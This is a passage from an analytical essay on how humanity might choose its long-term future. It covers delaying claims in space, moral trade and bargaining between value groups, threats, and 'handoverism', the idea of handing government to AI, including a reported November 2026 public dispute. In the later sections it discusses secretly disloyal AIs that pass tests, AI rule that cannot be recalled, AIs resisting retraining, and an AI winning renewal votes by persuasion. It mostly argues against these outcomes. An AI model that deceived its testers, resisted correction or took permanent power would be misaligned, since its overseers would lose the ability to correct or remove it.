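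Waiting may also change what people conclude. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people with false beliefs do worse in war and commerce, so people might reason worse in a world without growth or competition. They would also have more reason to use moral arguments as weapons if they could get richer only at someone else's expense. Ord doesn't propose to stop growth, so this is less of a problem for his version. A reader argued that many altruists formed their values in response to urgent problems, and that people who reflected after solving those problems might come to care about different things. This point applies to Ord's version too.

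Someone also has to decide when people have reflected enough. One reader asked Dai how we would know when humans were safe, and later said he had suspected the answer was "never". A fixed date could come too early, but without one, whoever judges that people aren't ready can stay in charge.

Postponing a decision can still be fairer than making it. A judge who adjourns an eviction case favors the tenant for now by letting him stay in the house, but the landlord can still argue his case later. A postponement is fairer in this way only if the people it disadvantages can still be heard and whoever enforces it doesn't gain enough power to settle the matter alone. Soares's distinction between making the world safe and deciding its future depends on the same two conditions.

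### Delaying claims to space

A decision to wait still leaves much to decide, including who may claim resources in space. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) explains that the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that captured much of it could turn a short technological lead into permanent superiority without a war. Nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system. MacAskill, who wrote the essay, suggests delaying large-scale claims in space and favours agreements that expire unless people renew them, as Jefferson wanted for every law.

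Suppose governments agree that for 20 years nobody may claim resources beyond the solar system, or use large amounts within it, without international approval. Companies with rockets would lose an early advantage, and poorer countries would gain time to catch up. Having no agreement would also favor some parties over others. The United States already takes a permissive view of private companies extracting resources in space, so much would probably go to whoever got there first.

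The delay itself would do very little harm to the long-term future. Ord has calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of what it could achieve. People alive now might lose more if energy from space would have made them richer.

Governments might refuse to give up anything today for a problem that seems remote, so MacAskill suggests that the restrictions could take effect only when the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of the Earth's. But if the space economy then doubled every six months while the Earth's did not grow, it would match the Earth's in about three years and four months. The countries that set up Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with an interim agreement and later took four years to replace it with a permanent one, even though they were only dividing up a communications system. A trigger at 1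 percent might therefore leave too little time to negotiate, and governments would do better to agree on the main rules beforehand.

They would also have to decide what to allow in the meantime. MacAskill suggests an exception for travel beyond the solar system if others can verify that its purpose is scientific. But a probe that could build a telescope when it arrived could probably build a factory too. Nobody could easily catch a spacecraft travelling at nearly the speed of light, so inspectors would have to check it before launch. The countries that controlled the inspections would then have power over everyone else's plans.

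Under a broad treaty, each government would speak for its own citizens, including those who never chose it. Future people would depend on whoever chose to speak for them. The treaty would still give more people a say than a decision by one company or by the council of 51.

After 20 years, the countries might still disagree about who should own the stars. If the treaty then lapsed, the fastest countries would take them, so those with good rockets would have little reason to compromise. If the treaty stayed in force until everyone agreed on a replacement, any country that liked the delay could prolong it forever by refusing to agree. The negotiators would have to choose between these rules, or find a better one, before the 20 years began.

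## Dividing the future among different moral views

Countries that still disagreed about who should own the stars could divide them and let each group build the future it believed in, without anyone having to win the moral argument. Full moral agreement looks unlikely, so in their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this kind of deal the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future. They also describe several ways it could fail.

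### Trading across a disagreement

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, imagines two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer so much in the modern meat industry. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor but eats meat, because he doesn't think animals matter morally. Neither changes the other's mind, but they agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Paul thinks sending several hundred dollars a year to poor people is well worth a slightly less convenient diet. Victoria roughly doubles what she achieves for animals at a modest cost.

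Ord defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. Even direct opponents can trade this way. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money instead to Oxfam, a charity they both support. Pelc (2025) argues in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that Democrats and Republicans, or the two sides of the abortion debate, could make similar deals.

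Few people do this. Before the 2012 American election, a website called Repledge offered to match donations meant for the two main parties against each other and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before any trades took place. Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is a lack of trust. Victoria can't see what Paul eats when she isn't there. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway, which even Paul may not know.

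MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible and to find deals that people would miss. Such contracts would prevent broken promises, but they can't show what someone would have done without them.

### Two groups and many galaxies

Forethought's larger example has the same structure. Most people might want a familiar kind of good society without today's worst problems, while a smaller group of utilitarians might want as much happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the utilitarians took every other reachable galaxy, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

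Suppose the traditionalist majority owns 90 percent of all resources but needs only 1 percent to be fully satisfied. The utilitarians own the other 10 percent and value every extra unit equally. We can score each group's outcome out of 100, where 100 is the best possible result by that group's own standards. Without trade, the traditionalists score 100 and the utilitarians 10. If the traditionalists hand over the 89 percent they don't need, they still score 100 and the utilitarians score 99.

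The traditionalists gain nothing from this, though, so they have no reason to agree unless the utilitarians own something they want. Suppose the Milky Way makes up 1 percent of all resources (its real share is far smaller), the traditionalists care only about the Milky Way, and each group starts with its share of every galaxy. The traditionalists then own only nine-tenths of the Milky Way. The utilitarians can offer them the remaining tenth in exchange for everything the traditionalists own elsewhere:

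| | Traditionalists | Utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 90 | 10 |
| Trade | 100 | 99 |

The utilitarians give up 0.1 percent of all resources and receive 89.1 percent, and both groups are better off.

The gain from trade disappears if the groups want incompatible things and each values every additional unit of resources as much as the last. Suppose the larger group wants to fill the universe with empty temples. Without trade, the temple builders score 90 and the utilitarians 10. If the temple builders give up 5 percent of all resources, the scores become 85 and 15. The scores always add up to 100, so any deal that helps one group hurts the other.

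Some people might prefer a fight to a fair division. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, considers someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this person only a quarter of the maximum value, while a 50% chance of getting all of it would give them half on average. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

Two groups can still gain if they find something that both value, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a "hybrid good". For example, each group might consider filling the temples with happy worshippers 80 percent as good as its own ideal. Two equally powerful groups could then each get 80 percent of their ideal, instead of the 50 percent they would get from an even split. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that even a perfect hybrid would only double what each group gets. A hundredfold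 gain would require something nearly ideal by the standards of a hundred groups.

The same article suggests that people could pool their resources for something that everyone values a little. Imagine that a million people own one galaxy each. Each of them values a galaxy full of copies of themselves at 1,000, a galaxy of other happy people at 1, and a galaxy of someone else's copies at 0. If they all make copies, each gets 1,000. If they all create happy people instead, each gets 1,000,000.

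But each owner would do even better by making copies while everyone else created happy people. If everyone did this, they would all be back at 1,000. Governments usually solve this problem with taxes, so although Forethought recommends spreading power widely, it warns against dividing the world into millions of independent territories that nobody could tax. The method also depends on what people have in common, because pooling their resources would make the future worse if their only shared wish were cruel.

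How much people could gain from trade depends on how many of them would be satisfied with a small share. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such people might become less common, because once everyone is extremely rich, most of their remaining desires may be ones they could always satisfy further with more resources.

### What the bargain depends on

Even when a deal could help everyone, people have to choose among many possible deals. Tomasik imagines a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. They could compromise by keeping the large animals the ecologists love most and reducing the number of insects.

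In Tomasik's illustration, if the welfarists score W out of 100, the ecologists can score up to 100 − W²/100. Suppose that without a deal they will fight for total control, and the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning. On average, the fight is worth 80 to the ecologists and 20 to the welfarists. Different rules for sharing the gains from a deal lead to different results:

| Rule | Welfarists | Ecologists |
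|---|---|---|
| No deal | 20 | 80 |
| Both sides gain equally | 31 | 91 |
| The product of the two gains is as large as possible | 33 | 89 |
| The total score is as large as possible, with neither side worse off | 45 | 80 |

The product rule, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution, gives the same answer whatever scale each side uses to measure its own values. The equal-gain and total-score rules require someone to decide that a point for the ecologists is worth as much as a point for the welfarists, which is itself a moral judgement.

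Starting power matters more than the choice of rule in this example. If each side had an even chance of winning the fight, the product rule would give the welfarists 61 instead of 33. Tomasik accepts that in such bargains "might makes right", because people who expect to win a fight won't settle for less than they could expect from fighting.

The result also depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose the fight would destroy half of what the winner hoped to enjoy, so that fighting is worth only 40 to the ecologists and 10 to the welfarists. The product rule would then give the welfarists 48 and the ecologists 77. A more destructive war helps the weaker side here because the stronger side has more to lose. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply bargaining rules to a person torn between moral theories. They make the general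 point that whoever has little to gain from agreement is in a stronger position.

Timing can also change the bargain. Many people today might happily give up any claim to a distant galaxy in return for long, healthy lives for their families, but they may want the galaxy once they have those lives. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) adds that people don't yet know what they would value after reflection, so they might now accept a fair procedure that they would reject later if they knew it would go against them.

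But an early deal can be unfair to a group that is still growing. Tomasik thinks concern for wild animals could spread a great deal, so he would not want its supporters to settle for too little now. He also thinks, though, that space would be easiest to divide before anyone sends out the first spacecraft to settle it. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, is about 110 million light-years across. If delegates from its edge travelled to a congress at the centre at the speed of light, and the decision came back at the same speed, their galaxies would wait 110 million years for it.

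### What a majority could forbid

Majority rule could block a deal even when the majority would lose almost nothing by accepting it. Suppose the traditionalists are the majority, find the utilitarians' blissful minds disgusting, and vote to ban them in every galaxy. If the utilitarians value nothing else, their score falls to 0, below the 10 they would have had without any trade. The traditionalists gain only the satisfaction of knowing that no such minds exist, even millions of light-years away.

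MacAskill compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Most people don't value these drugs much, a minority values them highly, and MacAskill thinks they are arguably not very harmful to society.

A minority can sometimes trade votes to avoid such a ban. Ord gives the example of an independent senator who holds the balance of power and supports several government bills in return for the policy she cares about most. This works only when the majority needs the minority's votes, so a group with 10 percent of the votes may have nothing to offer a united 90 percent. If the group instead owned 10 percent of the galaxies, it would always have something to trade.

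Property rights would protect minorities better than voting does, but they would protect harmful minorities too. A slave owner could also complain that the majority had forbidden what he valued most. So a divided world would still need a way to decide which practices to ban even if someone would pay to continue them.

### Threats

In a trade, each side offers something the other wants, while in a threat, one side offers not to do something the other hates. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat a large number of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, animals suffer. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for helping them. Either way, Bob would probably prefer a world in which Alice had never existed.

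If people carry out even a few threats, the harm could outweigh everything gained from trade. MacAskill considers a future in which carrying out threats uses 1 percent of all resources. Suppose the other 99 percent goes to whatever is good, and each unit spent on a threat does as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The future is then worth 99 − 1 = 98, compared with 100 if there were no threats. If harm counts for ten times as much as good, it is worth 99 − 10 = 89. If harm counts for a hundred times as much, it is worth 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe.

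Threats therefore matter most to people who think preventing suffering is far more important than creating happiness. They could reasonably prefer a world where nobody bargained and most resources went to waste. MacAskill estimates that suffering should count for about four to ten times as much as happiness. On that view, the threats in this example would do serious damage but leave the future well worth having. The damage could be much greater if people spent more than 1 percent on threats.

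Ord considers a milder version of the problem, in which someone who doesn't care about animals starts eating meat so that others will pay him to stop. This doesn't worry Ord much, because people would stop making such offers if they came to believe that the offers did more harm than good. That is a good answer for offers but not for threats, because Bob can't stop Alice from threatening him. He can refuse to pay, which may discourage her, but if she carries out her threat anyway, the animals suffer.

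Threats may also transfer power to the wrong people. Someone who cares about others is less likely to threaten them and has more to lose when someone else threatens those people, so decent people could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

Laws already forbid some kinds of blackmail, but MacAskill doubts that they could easily cover every harmful threat. For example, Bob can legally ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if this upsets her. MacAskill and Moorhouse think we should try hard to prevent the worst threats, even if this requires major sacrifices.

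### Who gets to bargain

Moral trade can help an unpopular view only if someone who holds it has something to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that trade could work even if only one person in a million reached the correct moral view and wanted to act on it. That would be about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If the council of 51 were a random sample of humanity, the chance of it including even one of them would be about 1 in 20,000.

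People outside the council could still argue for their views, but they could not bargain if the council controlled all property and armies. Concentrated power also reduces the gains from pooling resources. In the example with the million galaxy owners, creating happy people is better for everyone because there are so many owners. With only 500 owners, each would get 500 from pooling their galaxies and 1,000 from making copies, so they would all make copies.

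A ruler could choose to divide the future without bargaining with anyone. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) discusses the idea that someone who is unsure which moral theory is right should divide their resources in proportion to their confidence in each one. A ruler who was 90 percent confident in traditional values and 10 percent confident in utilitarianism might give the utilitarians a tenth of the galaxies.

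Simple division can be wasteful. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of Jane, a donor torn between a theory on which more people should be born and one on which fewer should. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should act as if supporters of the two theories had bargained with each other, and give everything to a charity that protects children from malaria, which is good to some extent under both theories.

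A dictator who followed this advice would be much less dangerous than one who was certain of a single view. But people whose views he dismissed completely would get nothing and have no way to make him reconsider.

### One plan or many territories

Under a single plan, people who lose the argument have to live with the result everywhere. Dividing the future at least gives each group somewhere to live by its own values. The online essay *Stratified Utopia* suggests keeping the region around Earth for familiar human values and using distant galaxies for stranger ones, such as filling space with as much wellbeing as possible. If the familiar region takes up 1 percent of the universe, each side might get 99 percent of what it wants.

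Its author considers this a reasonable compromise but finds it troubling that one side takes 99 percent of the stars. The fairness of the division depends on whether we compare how much people own or how satisfied they are. The traditionalists have little reason to complain if they want nothing more, but their descendants might want more when the rest already belongs to someone else.

Some things are also hard to divide. Two religions may both want the same hill in Jerusalem, and no number of galaxies would make up for losing it. Tomasik notes that people can become less willing to give up something sacred when offered money for it, though they may accept a sacred concession in return.

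Other people care about what happens everywhere. Someone who thinks suffering is terrible wherever it occurs won't be satisfied with one peaceful galaxy of her own. Tomasik suggests that people like her could give up some of their stars if others agreed to use software that doesn't suffer, even if it took slightly more resources to run. This could prevent a great deal of suffering, but it would also give others a reason to threaten to cause more.

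A divided future would last only if people kept to the agreement or could defend their borders. *Stratified Utopia* gives its proposal only about a 5 percent chance of being realised, partly because people may break old agreements or find that attack is easier than defence. A single plan for everyone leaves no borders to fight over, but any mistake in it would affect everyone, and there would be no other society to learn from or escape to.

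Borders strong enough to stop anyone from conquering a galaxy would also stop anyone from rescuing the people in it. Its founders may have agreed to the division, but a child born there a thousand years later did not, and her rulers may be free to enslave or torture her. A right to leave would help only if she knew about it, had a ship and had somewhere to go.

The groups could agree on a few universal limits before they separated, such as bans on slavery, torture and threats, and a guaranteed right to leave. Enforcing these limits would be harder. Tomasik suggests settling each galaxy with a mixture of groups who could keep one another in check, though one group might still defeat the others. The founders could also build the limits into the AI systems that ran each settlement, but someone would have to inspect every spacecraft before launch and stop any that failed inspection.

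Limits that nobody could escape would therefore require something close to a singleton, at least on those subjects. A set of rules enforced everywhere could be a singleton even without a world government. If several independent powers each enforced the limits only at home, the limits would protect people only until one of those powers decided to drop them.

An enforcer strong enough to stop torture in any galaxy might also be strong enough to impose its own values there. Its founders could reduce this danger by giving it only a few limits to enforce and dividing control of enforcement among groups that distrust one another. But somebody would still have to decide whom the limits protect, and a ban on torture would not protect digital minds if the people who wrote it did not believe such minds could suffer.

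## Whether an AI should make the choice

The council of 51 might not trust any human group, including itself, to set the world's course, and might give the job to an AI instead. This would go further than asking an AI to work out what people would want on reflection, because the AI would act on its own judgement of what is best.

People in AI safety call support for this idea "handoverism". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits the essayist Scott Alexander with the cleanest definition: handoverists, unlike successionists, put human interests first, but think that putting well-designed AIs in control might serve those interests best.

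### From doing a task to ruling

"Letting AI decide" can mean at least four arrangements. In the case of a country's budget, they would be:

- The finance minister decides what the budget should achieve, and an AI does the sums and drafts the bill.
- An AI recommends a budget, and parliament votes on it.
- An AI sets the budget, and parliament can overrule or replace it.
- An AI sets the budget, and nobody can overrule or remove it.

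Many countries already let an independent central bank set interest rates under a law that parliament can still change. An AI could have similar authority over many subjects without ending self-government.

A country's arrangement in practice can differ from its arrangement in law. Ministers who have approved 10,000 recommendations in a row without understanding them are no longer taking advice in any useful sense. Parliament may have a legal right to dismiss an AI but be unable to do so because the hospitals and power stations would stop the next day. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who thinks organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals were. A country could move from the first arrangement to the last in this way without deciding to.

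### The case for AI rule

The main argument for letting an AI choose is that a wise enough AI would govern better than people do. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, supporters compare government to driving. They say that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. By the same reasoning, if an AI had proved better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be foolish, and perhaps wrong, to keep it from taking charge.

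A health minister who rejected an AI that would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, just to keep decisions in human hands, would owe the families of those who died an explanation. But she could get most of the benefit from an AI that she could overrule. Letting an AI drive a car differs from letting it govern, because passengers still choose where to go. We can also judge its driving by counting crashes, which everyone agrees are bad. People disagree about the right balance between freedom and safety, so we can't count how often a government gets it wrong.

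Handoverists can also point out that human rulers take bribes, fear coups and favor their relatives, and that billions of people live under governments they can't vote out. Those people would lose little self-government if a benevolent AI replaced their dictator. But people can capture an AI too, because whoever trains it has more influence over it than any lobbyist has over a president, and may be able to hide that influence.

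Other people accept AI rule without much enthusiasm. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a man who builds AI at one of the large companies and told her that he would prefer a different outcome but could see no other once superintelligence existed, and that he was more afraid of everyone dying. Mowshowitz dislikes handover but says that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is worse or unstable. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested using AIs to monitor other AIs, and keeping the trustworthy ones far enough ahead to contain the rest. Mowshowitz replies that this would require limiting how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to do that.

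If there is no stable alternative to handing the choice to an AI, that supports handing it over only if people cannot stop superintelligence from being built. If they can, the lack of an alternative is at least as good a reason not to build superintelligence.

Alexander describes five versions of handover. Teslo thinks he favours the last, which he calls "God". In it, people who had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anyone could be sure of its benevolence.

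Whether a right to recall a governing AI does more good than harm depends on how often people would wrongly dismiss a good one. As a rough illustration, suppose developers build 1,000 AIs, 100 of which are secretly disloyal, and tests catch 90 of the 100. Then 910 AIs pass, 10 of them disloyal. Suppose also that a good AI's government scores 100, an ordinary human one 60 and a disloyal AI's 0. Replacing all 10 disloyal AIs with human government would gain 600 points, but each wrongly dismissed good AI would lose 40. If people dismissed more than 15 of the 900 good AIs, the right of recall would do more harm than good.

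This is a serious argument for permanent rule, but it holds only if the tests are very good. If they caught 10 of the 100 disloyal AIs, 90 would pass, and recall would be worth having unless people dismissed more than 135 good AIs. Nobody knows the real figures, because a disloyal AI that behaves well during tests looks just like a loyal one. The calculation also treats every dismissal as final, but people could reappoint a good AI they regretted dismissing, whereas they could never remove a bad one that ruled permanently.

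### The case against AI rule

Good results might not be enough to justify letting an AI choose. Adults have a right to choose their own careers even if an expert would choose better for them, and a people may have a similar right to run its own affairs. On Pettit's view, citizens ruled by even the kindest AI would be unfree, like slaves with a kind master.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill rejected the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. He worried about what sort of human beings the despot's subjects would become. He imagined a ruler of superhuman energy managing everything for a passive people, who would have little reason to think about public affairs because their thoughts would change nothing.

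People lose skills they stop using. In 2013 the US aviation regulator advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that constant use of autopilots was eroding their ability to handle a plane. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Jack Despain Zhou, 2026) gives smaller examples, such as a speaker whose slides Claude had obviously written, and a friend who used a couple of days of prompts to take a world record in a Pokémon game he had never tried to speedrun himself.

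People need to be able to judge a government to notice when it has gone wrong. Losing that skill would do harm, unlike losing the ability to plough a field, which few people in rich countries have or need. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could then keep the legal right to recall an AI but not know when to use that right.

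An AI's values also come largely from whoever trained it. If the council trained the AI, the council would already have made much of the choice, as Lewis's Conditioners did. It might have passed on mistakes that nobody had noticed. An AI trained in 1960 on the best medical opinion would have classed homosexuality as a mental illness, as American psychiatrists did until 1973. They changed their minds partly because gay activists disrupted their meetings and argued with them.

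A wise AI might have found that mistake sooner, without any protests. Whether it would have depends on how reflection changes a mind's values. If reflection leads any intelligent mind toward better values, an AI's early errors matter little. If it mostly develops the values a mind starts with, an AI that ruled permanently could keep its errors forever and get better at defending them.

### The dispute of November 2026

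Handoverism became a public controversy in November 2026. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, wrote on 11 November that many people there saw rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. She objected that people would become comfortable inhabitants of a civilisation they no longer directed. She found it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or what part most people's consent would play. Parekh reports her estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, as does a higher share of people in core roles inside them. The estimate is an informed impression from her conversations during those weeks with people in and around the companies, not a survey result.

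Leaders of two AI companies also spoke against the idea that month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was a terrible sales pitch.

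On 25 November the news site Axios published the report by Mills. Citing unnamed sources, she wrote that many people at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She reported that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. She also listed earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. In a 2024 essay he had described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

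Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but said he had mixed views on letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He accepted that society might need to limit how independently AI builds its successors, and to slow some uses so that people could adjust to losing jobs. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as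 "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is sound, but it doesn't cover everything he had said. Driving is a task, but deciding who gets what in an economy is governing, and if nobody could overrule the AIs, it would be the kind of governing he now rejects. He had offered this as only one possibility, though, and had suggested that the AIs' criteria could derive from human values. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

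The Straits Times notes that his reply did not address the earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to a counterexample he could find is a 2023 Anthropic slide that imagined a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubts that the company had fully approved it.

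The executives disagree less than they appear to. At a conference that month, Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and all these companies sell systems that do more and more work on their own. Dean Ball, who leads a policy team at OpenAI, told Mills that handoverism is extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good. He calls handoverism the "silent consensus", but the safety researcher Jan Leike rejects that description. Ball wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that posts on his team's blog give their authors' views, not OpenAI's.

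Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, thinks the argument starts too late, because a democratic process would first decide whether to build a technology meant to replace human labour. He doubts that any public would vote for it. In September Amodei told CBS that some kind of joint governance by elected governments might be the right direction, but that it would take years. He has also written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If Amodei is right about both, such AI could arrive before the governments are ready to oversee it.

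### What developers tell their models about power

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help any person or small group, including Anthropic itself, gain extreme power illegitimately. Anthropic reasons that if AIs replace the soldiers and officials who could once refuse a tyrant's orders, the AIs should be able to refuse too. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it fairly or by fraud and force, whether courts, elections and the press can still check it, and whether its holders act openly.

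Anthropic gives its own official decision-making processes the last word on safety, including who may correct its model, Claude. It bases this on current law and custom, which make it responsible for Claude, and claims no special wisdom. Claude may object and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic also writes that giving AIs high-stakes power that nobody could take back calls for extreme caution, and that it wants to avoid such decisions now wherever possible, which rules out an early handover but not a later one.

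OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI commits to keeping humanity in control of how people use AI and shape its behaviour. It also promises not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. The Spec's basic rules outrank any request from a business customer or user, and they forbid a model to adopt survival, avoiding shutdown or gathering resources as its own goals. Both companies therefore expect their models to accept correction. OpenAI mostly addresses concentrated power by making promises about its own conduct, while Anthropic directly tells its model to refuse to help concentrate power, even if Anthropic asks.

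An instruction like Anthropic's can't fully protect the public from the company that wrote it. If Anthropic's leaders asked Claude to help them seize power, Claude could refuse, but they could then retrain it until it agreed. If Claude resisted retraining, nobody could repair it when its values were wrong. To protect the public, someone outside the company would have to be able to see what the company was training its models to do.

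The public has had little influence on these documents so far. Anthropic and a nonprofit once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, but Lovely points out that companies decide whether and how to use such advice. Amodei has suggested that representative governments could contribute to the constitution, though not yet, because he thinks legislatures are too slow.

### Whether a vote could make AI rule permanent

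Suppose the public voted to let an AI rule forever. Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains an argument against treating that vote as binding. Mill thought that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery. We usually let people do as they choose because we respect their liberty. A man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty, so the reason for respecting his choice no longer applies. Similarly, we respect votes because people should govern themselves, and that reason does not apply to a vote to give up self-government permanently.

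Mill's argument does not rule out every irreversible decision. Russia sold Alaska for good, but Russians could still decide other things. Germany's constitution permanently forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, which protects the power of later voters.

Robert Nozick, among others, rejected Mill's conclusion and thought that a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. But even on his view, people may sell only themselves. If 60 percent of voters chose permanent AI rule, they would also be selling the other 40 percent. Even a unanimous vote would leave out everyone born later.

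Denmark once tried to give up self-government permanently. In 1660 an assembly of nobles, clergy and townsmen, meeting in Copenhagen while the king kept the city gates shut, made the monarchy hereditary. A law of 1665 gave the king absolute power and forbade his successors to give any of it away. Absolute rule lasted until 1848, when a new king, Frederick VII, agreed to a constitution after a crowd demanded one. The Danes regained a share of power because kings die and can change their minds. People ruled by an AI built never to change could not regain power this way.

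A permanent handover would be easier to defend if the alternative were extinction. Someone who would otherwise die may reasonably accept slavery, and few of us would blame a people for choosing rule by a kind AI over a war that killed everyone. But emergency power should end with the emergency, so voters would need good reason to think that no temporary handover would work.

A vote could more plausibly authorise an AI to govern for ten years, with power returning to people unless they voted to renew. Voters would have to keep human institutions capable of taking over, perhaps by leaving some regions under human government, which would also let them compare human and AI government. Even then, an AI that could out-argue everyone might win every renewal, and voters would find it hard to tell whether it governed well or was just persuasive. They could at least insist on hearing the case against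 renewal from people and other AIs that it did not control.
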